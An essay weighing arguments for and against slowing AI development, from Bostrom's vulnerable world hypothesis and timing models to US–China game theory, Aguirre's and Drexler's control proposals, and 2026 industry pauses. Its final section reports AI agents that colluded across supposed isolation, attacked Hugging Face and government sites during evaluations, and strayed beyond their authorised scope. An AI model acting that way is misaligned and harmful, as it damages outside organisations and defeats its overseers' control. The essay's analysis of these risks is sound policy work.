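Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably stop states from doing them. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis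 is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Persuading most of the would-be destroyers to change their minds would help little. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. It might take one, a thousand or a million users to devastate civilisation. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number of users reduces it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

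The remaining option is policing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. If a single attack could kill everybody, even a force that stopped 99.99% would more likely than not miss at least one. So he considers a system far beyond any that exists, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI systems would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers could send a drone or a police unit if something looked suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

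Watching citizens does little to restrain governments. If a new weapon let a state win safely by attacking first, every state would have a reason to attack. Bostrom thinks only strong global governance could reliably prevent this. Under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower would be enough.

Bostrom doesn't claim that all this would be worth it on balance. The same surveillance would protect despots from rebellion, and a world government with a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Innocent people would suffer even if the system worked as intended. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

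In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also lists milder measures. One is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling everyone a machine that makes it. Another is to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them. These measures are much less open to abuse, but they work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. Bostrom worries that an unforeseen danger might leave governments only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. A government could build one early and leave it mostly switched off, but then it would be ready for a future tyrant to use.

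A project to build superintelligence could concentrate power without any surveillance. As MacAskill notes in his proposals for Forethought, the project's managers would have to decide whom the AI obeys. The obvious answer is their own governing board, at least where the written rules are unclear. If AI systems soon did more than 99% of the economy's work, that board would decide what happened to the world. It would give power back to voters or other countries only if it wanted to. MacAskill thinks even a democracy could well become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed people to work or fight.

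This is why relying on a single leader or project to slow AI down is risky. MacAskill would divide power within the leading country and also give other countries some leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and because chip factories are slow to build, these countries would have real bargaining power early on. They and other democracies could strengthen it by building more data centres and better factories. But he grants that measures like these might contribute to an arms race, because a country with the means to restrain the leader also has much of what it needs to compete.

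### Mistakes by people who mean well

Even enforcers whom everyone can trust may forbid the wrong things. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a classic reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. A shipper, for example, may know which steamers are sailing half empty. No planner can collect all this knowledge, but prices let people use it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

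Somebody planning the long-run future would need even more of this scattered knowledge, including what people not yet born will want. AI could collect far more information than any ministry could in 1945, but some of the knowledge won't exist until people try things. However, Hayek's argument depends on prices, or something like them, to convey the knowledge, and no price reflects the harm a laboratory's virus could do to strangers. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to planning how everyone should live than to banning such a virus.

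The political scientist James C. Scott collected cases of failed planning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed forests with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and harvest. The first planting did well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The second did much worse, but because trees grow slowly, the damage took about a century to become clear. Scott thinks schemes like this become disasters when planners simplify what they don't understand, are very confident in science, can use the force of the state, and face a society too weak to resist. He recommends small, reversible steps.

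A world authority over AI could easily meet all four of his conditions. But Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they don't show how often large schemes fail. The worldwide campaign against smallpox was a large scheme that eradicated the disease. It had one clear goal that nearly everyone shared, and health workers could see within weeks whether an outbreak had ended. Preventing a particular catastrophe can be like this. Choosing the best future for everyone is harder because people disagree about what is best and, as with planting a forest, the results could take decades to appear.

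When the best futures are rare, a planner's approval is also more likely to be mistaken. Suppose one future in ten is excellent and the planner judges each future correctly 90% of the time. Out of a hundred futures, the planner approves nine of the ten excellent ones and nine of the other ninety, so half of the approved futures aren't excellent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a different mistake, wanting too much control. His 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* examines the common argument that we should fear AI because a powerful mind whose values differ even slightly from ours would probably create a future almost worthless to us. The argument also applies to humans, since other people's values differ slightly from ours, and our grandchildren's will too. Anyone who accepts it in full therefore has a reason to want control over everyone who comes later.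 Carlsmith connects this with C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which warned that a generation able to shape its successors' values would hold power over all later generations.

Carlsmith cautions against simply trusting AI systems, citing Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and treated them as friends until one killed him. Carlsmith looks instead to the norms that help people with different values live together, such as respect for one another's lives and boundaries. These norms allow us to stop an AI that would kill or rob people, but don't give us a right to decide what every future mind should care about.

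This is a good limit on how people treat beings that already exist, but it gives less guidance to those who create new ones. An engineer who trains an AI system has to give it some values, and leaving them to chance doesn't make them the system's own choice. The engineer can still choose whether those values only rule out violence and theft or settle what the whole future should look like.

### The cost of waiting

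Delay has a downside too. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that if ten billion people could live around each of the roughly $10^{13}$ stars in our supercluster of galaxies, we would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second we delay settling them.

This sounds like an argument for haste, but galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, Bostrom concludes, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The price of a single year is therefore at most about

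$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-9},$$

or a billionth of all future value. Ten years cost a hundred-millionth, so a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point repays them.

On this view, whether a delay is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely. If a ten-year pause pushed AI research into secret military programmes and raised the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the added risk would do 100,000 times as much harm as the lost years.

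The result is very different on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, but not the loss of people who never come to exist. Extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. But he added that if some of them might live long enough to benefit from space colonization, they would need technology to advance quickly as well as safely.

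More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has worked out what this view implies for AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live for around $1/0.0007 \approx 1{,}400$ years. Launching it now, with a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, increases life expectancy if

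$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Giving everyone a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of dying immediately would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anybody would agree to it. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and his later models give extra years less weight the longer a life already is. Under the risk-weighted theory of choice, people would be more cautious still.

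The choice also isn't between now and never. Suppose that everyone faces a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch, as in Bostrom's basic timing model, and that the risk from AI at a given moment is $r$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work reduces $r$ each year by more than

$$\frac{1-r}{40} - \frac{1}{1{,}400}.$$

The first term is the chance that a person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have gone well. The second is a small credit for the extra year of ordinary life before the launch. At a risk of 50%, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, roughly twelve million times the reduction needed on the view that counts all future people. The table applies this rule to a risk that starts at 50%.

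| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |

The longest delays make sense when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the best delay in his models is usually under ten years. It is longer if people care less about years in the distant future. It is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if the interests of the old, the sick and the poor count for more, since these people have the least to lose and are least able to wait.

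The constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are, though. Bostrom's own figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is 2.5%, which is too high for the near term because most people alive now won't die for decades. With the real rate, a year's delay when the risk is 50% has to reduce that risk by only about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

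Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, people Häggström's age have more reason to hurry than the young do, but only if waiting would do little to reduce the danger, and that can't be determined from the model. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the model leaves out important factors, including how the answer would change for someone who mainly wants to minimise existential risk.

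His advice also assumes that whoever is ready to launch advanced AI can pause first. But that is when the prize is closest and rivals have the strongest reason to overtake.

### Why a rival may not slow down

A slowdown between two powers can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose that each year the United States and China each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, racing is always the better choice.

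In his proposals for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the two countries are in a repeated game. Spying on large AI projects is feasible, so each country would soon find out if the other sped up and could then speed up too. He also thinks both governments would want to avoid a very fast takeoff, since an economy that doubled every six months could remove current leaders from power.

Repetition can make holding back rational. Let $\delta$ be how much a country values next year's result compared with this year's, and suppose that once anyone cheats, both race forever. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating if

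$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. If it takes $n$ years to discover the cheating, the condition becomes $\delta^n \ge 0.5$. A country with a $\delta$ of 0.9 would still hold back if discovery took six years, but not if it took seven.

The danger is that one year's head start could end the game. If it gives the cheat a probability $w$ of winning for good, and so of getting 5 every year from then on, holding back requires

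$$\delta(1-w) \ge 0.5.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, cooperation fails once $w$ is above about 44%. MacAskill accepts that AI could advance fast enough to create a strong temptation to break an agreement and leap ahead. His argument is therefore most convincing for the early stages and for things that spies and satellites can see. Two countries could each agree to limit how many power stations or chips they build a year and check that the other complies, but improvements in software are much easier to hide.

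Another approach is to change what the two sides stand to gain. MacAskill observes that 80% of an enormous pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes a similar point with an example in which total wealth grows a thousandfold. Two equal powers can share the gains equally, or fight so that the winner gets 90% and the loser stays as wealthy as it is today. If every extra unit of wealth were equally valuable, a power would fight if its chance of winning was above about 56%. If each doubling of wealth were equally valuable, it would have to be more than 92% sure of winning, and Drexler thinks nobody could justifiably be so confident. But a government that fears conquest cares about its share as well as its wealth, so abundance alone won't stop the race. Each side also needs to know that the other can't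 attack it successfully.

Attempts to slow down can also backfire, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, an exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into the military, where fewer people can see it. Countries might go to war over accusations of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ended, giving people no chance to get used to weaker systems first. A pause that came too early would look pointless, so fewer people would support one later when it mattered.

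### Closing the gates, or dividing up the work

Two proposals try to keep people in control of advanced AI with fewer sacrifices. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would require companies to account for the computation they use, and would set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Security features inside the chips would help enforce these limits, as similar features already enforce some limits in phones. Companies that built systems combining all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while weaker or narrower systems would face lighter rules.

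Aguirre still wants companies to build powerful AI tools for medicine, science and education, as long as they lack at least one of the three properties. He also allows that humanity might later decide to build more independent systems, once it understands how to do so safely. His plan therefore narrows the near future to protect a later choice, which roughly fits the case for option value. But he wants humanity as a whole to make that choice, and no institution exists through which it could.

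The plan is easier to enforce than most bans because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. But it limits computation, which is only a stand-in for ability. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years the same limit would allow systems that had once needed about 1,000 times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. In the worst case Bostrom describes, the ban holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern it.

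In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes allowing AI of any ability but organising it differently. He points out that no single person understood or controlled every part of the Moon landings. Planners proposed options, managers chose among them, and teams carried out limited tasks while others checked the results. AI systems could fill most of these roles. Several competing models would draft plans and criticise one another's work, people would choose among the plans, and specialised systems would carry out each task with a fixed budget. A system that only has to finish a job on time has no reason to gather endless resources. Drexler also expects collusion to be difficult, because the critics and monitors would be diverse systems with opposing jobs.

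Drexler would have countries rely on verification and defence instead of a central authority. Inspectors could look for threats without learning other secrets by using automated redaction, limits on queries and permissions from several parties. AI could also help countries mass-produce defensive systems until attacking became pointless. Leaders wouldn't have to agree to any of this yet. Analysts could prepare the plans now in case a crisis changed their leaders' minds.

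| | Aguirre | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| What people may build | Tools that lack high autonomy, generality or intelligence | AI of any ability, working on limited tasks |
| How countries check one another | By tracking chips and computation | By inspections that protect other secrets |
| Who could abuse the arrangement | Whoever controls the limits | Whoever gives the AI its orders |
| What could defeat it | Ways to get the same ability from less computation | Rivals who build independent agents, or attacks that no defence can stop |

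Drexler's design requires much less central power, but it describes what people could build and can't stop anyone from building something else. A more basic problem, Nielsen argues, is that a perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He also thinks some recipes for ruin may be so hard to defend against that the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to them. If he is right, defence and verification won't always be enough, and some of the central power Drexler hopes to avoid would become necessary.

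### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows that a promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

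An accident did more to slow things down. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is a warning for designs like Drexler's, which rely on keeping AI systems separate, although these agents weren't the opposing critics and monitors he has in mind.

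OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). No outside body required either pause or decided when it should end. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the delay was probably short. Nobody outside the company can say, though, when the model would otherwise have appeared.

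On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Both companies gave up some secrecy by doing so. But evaluators slow development only if somebody acts on what they find. The other two steps would directly affect the pace, but no company can take them alone.

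OpenAI made a larger sacrifice later that month, when it paused training of its latest models. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). This pause had no end date, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its condition for resuming. Its rivals didn't stop, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though with restricted access at first.

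The US government chose not to bind AI companies by law. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026). It doesn't limit what the companies may build or how fast. Days earlier, Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). Without a law, any company that slows down has to trust its competitors to do the same.

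The talks with China could matter more for that kind of trust between governments. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the repeated game requires each side to see whether the other is holding back, and so far they have agreed on neither limits to AI development nor a way to check them.
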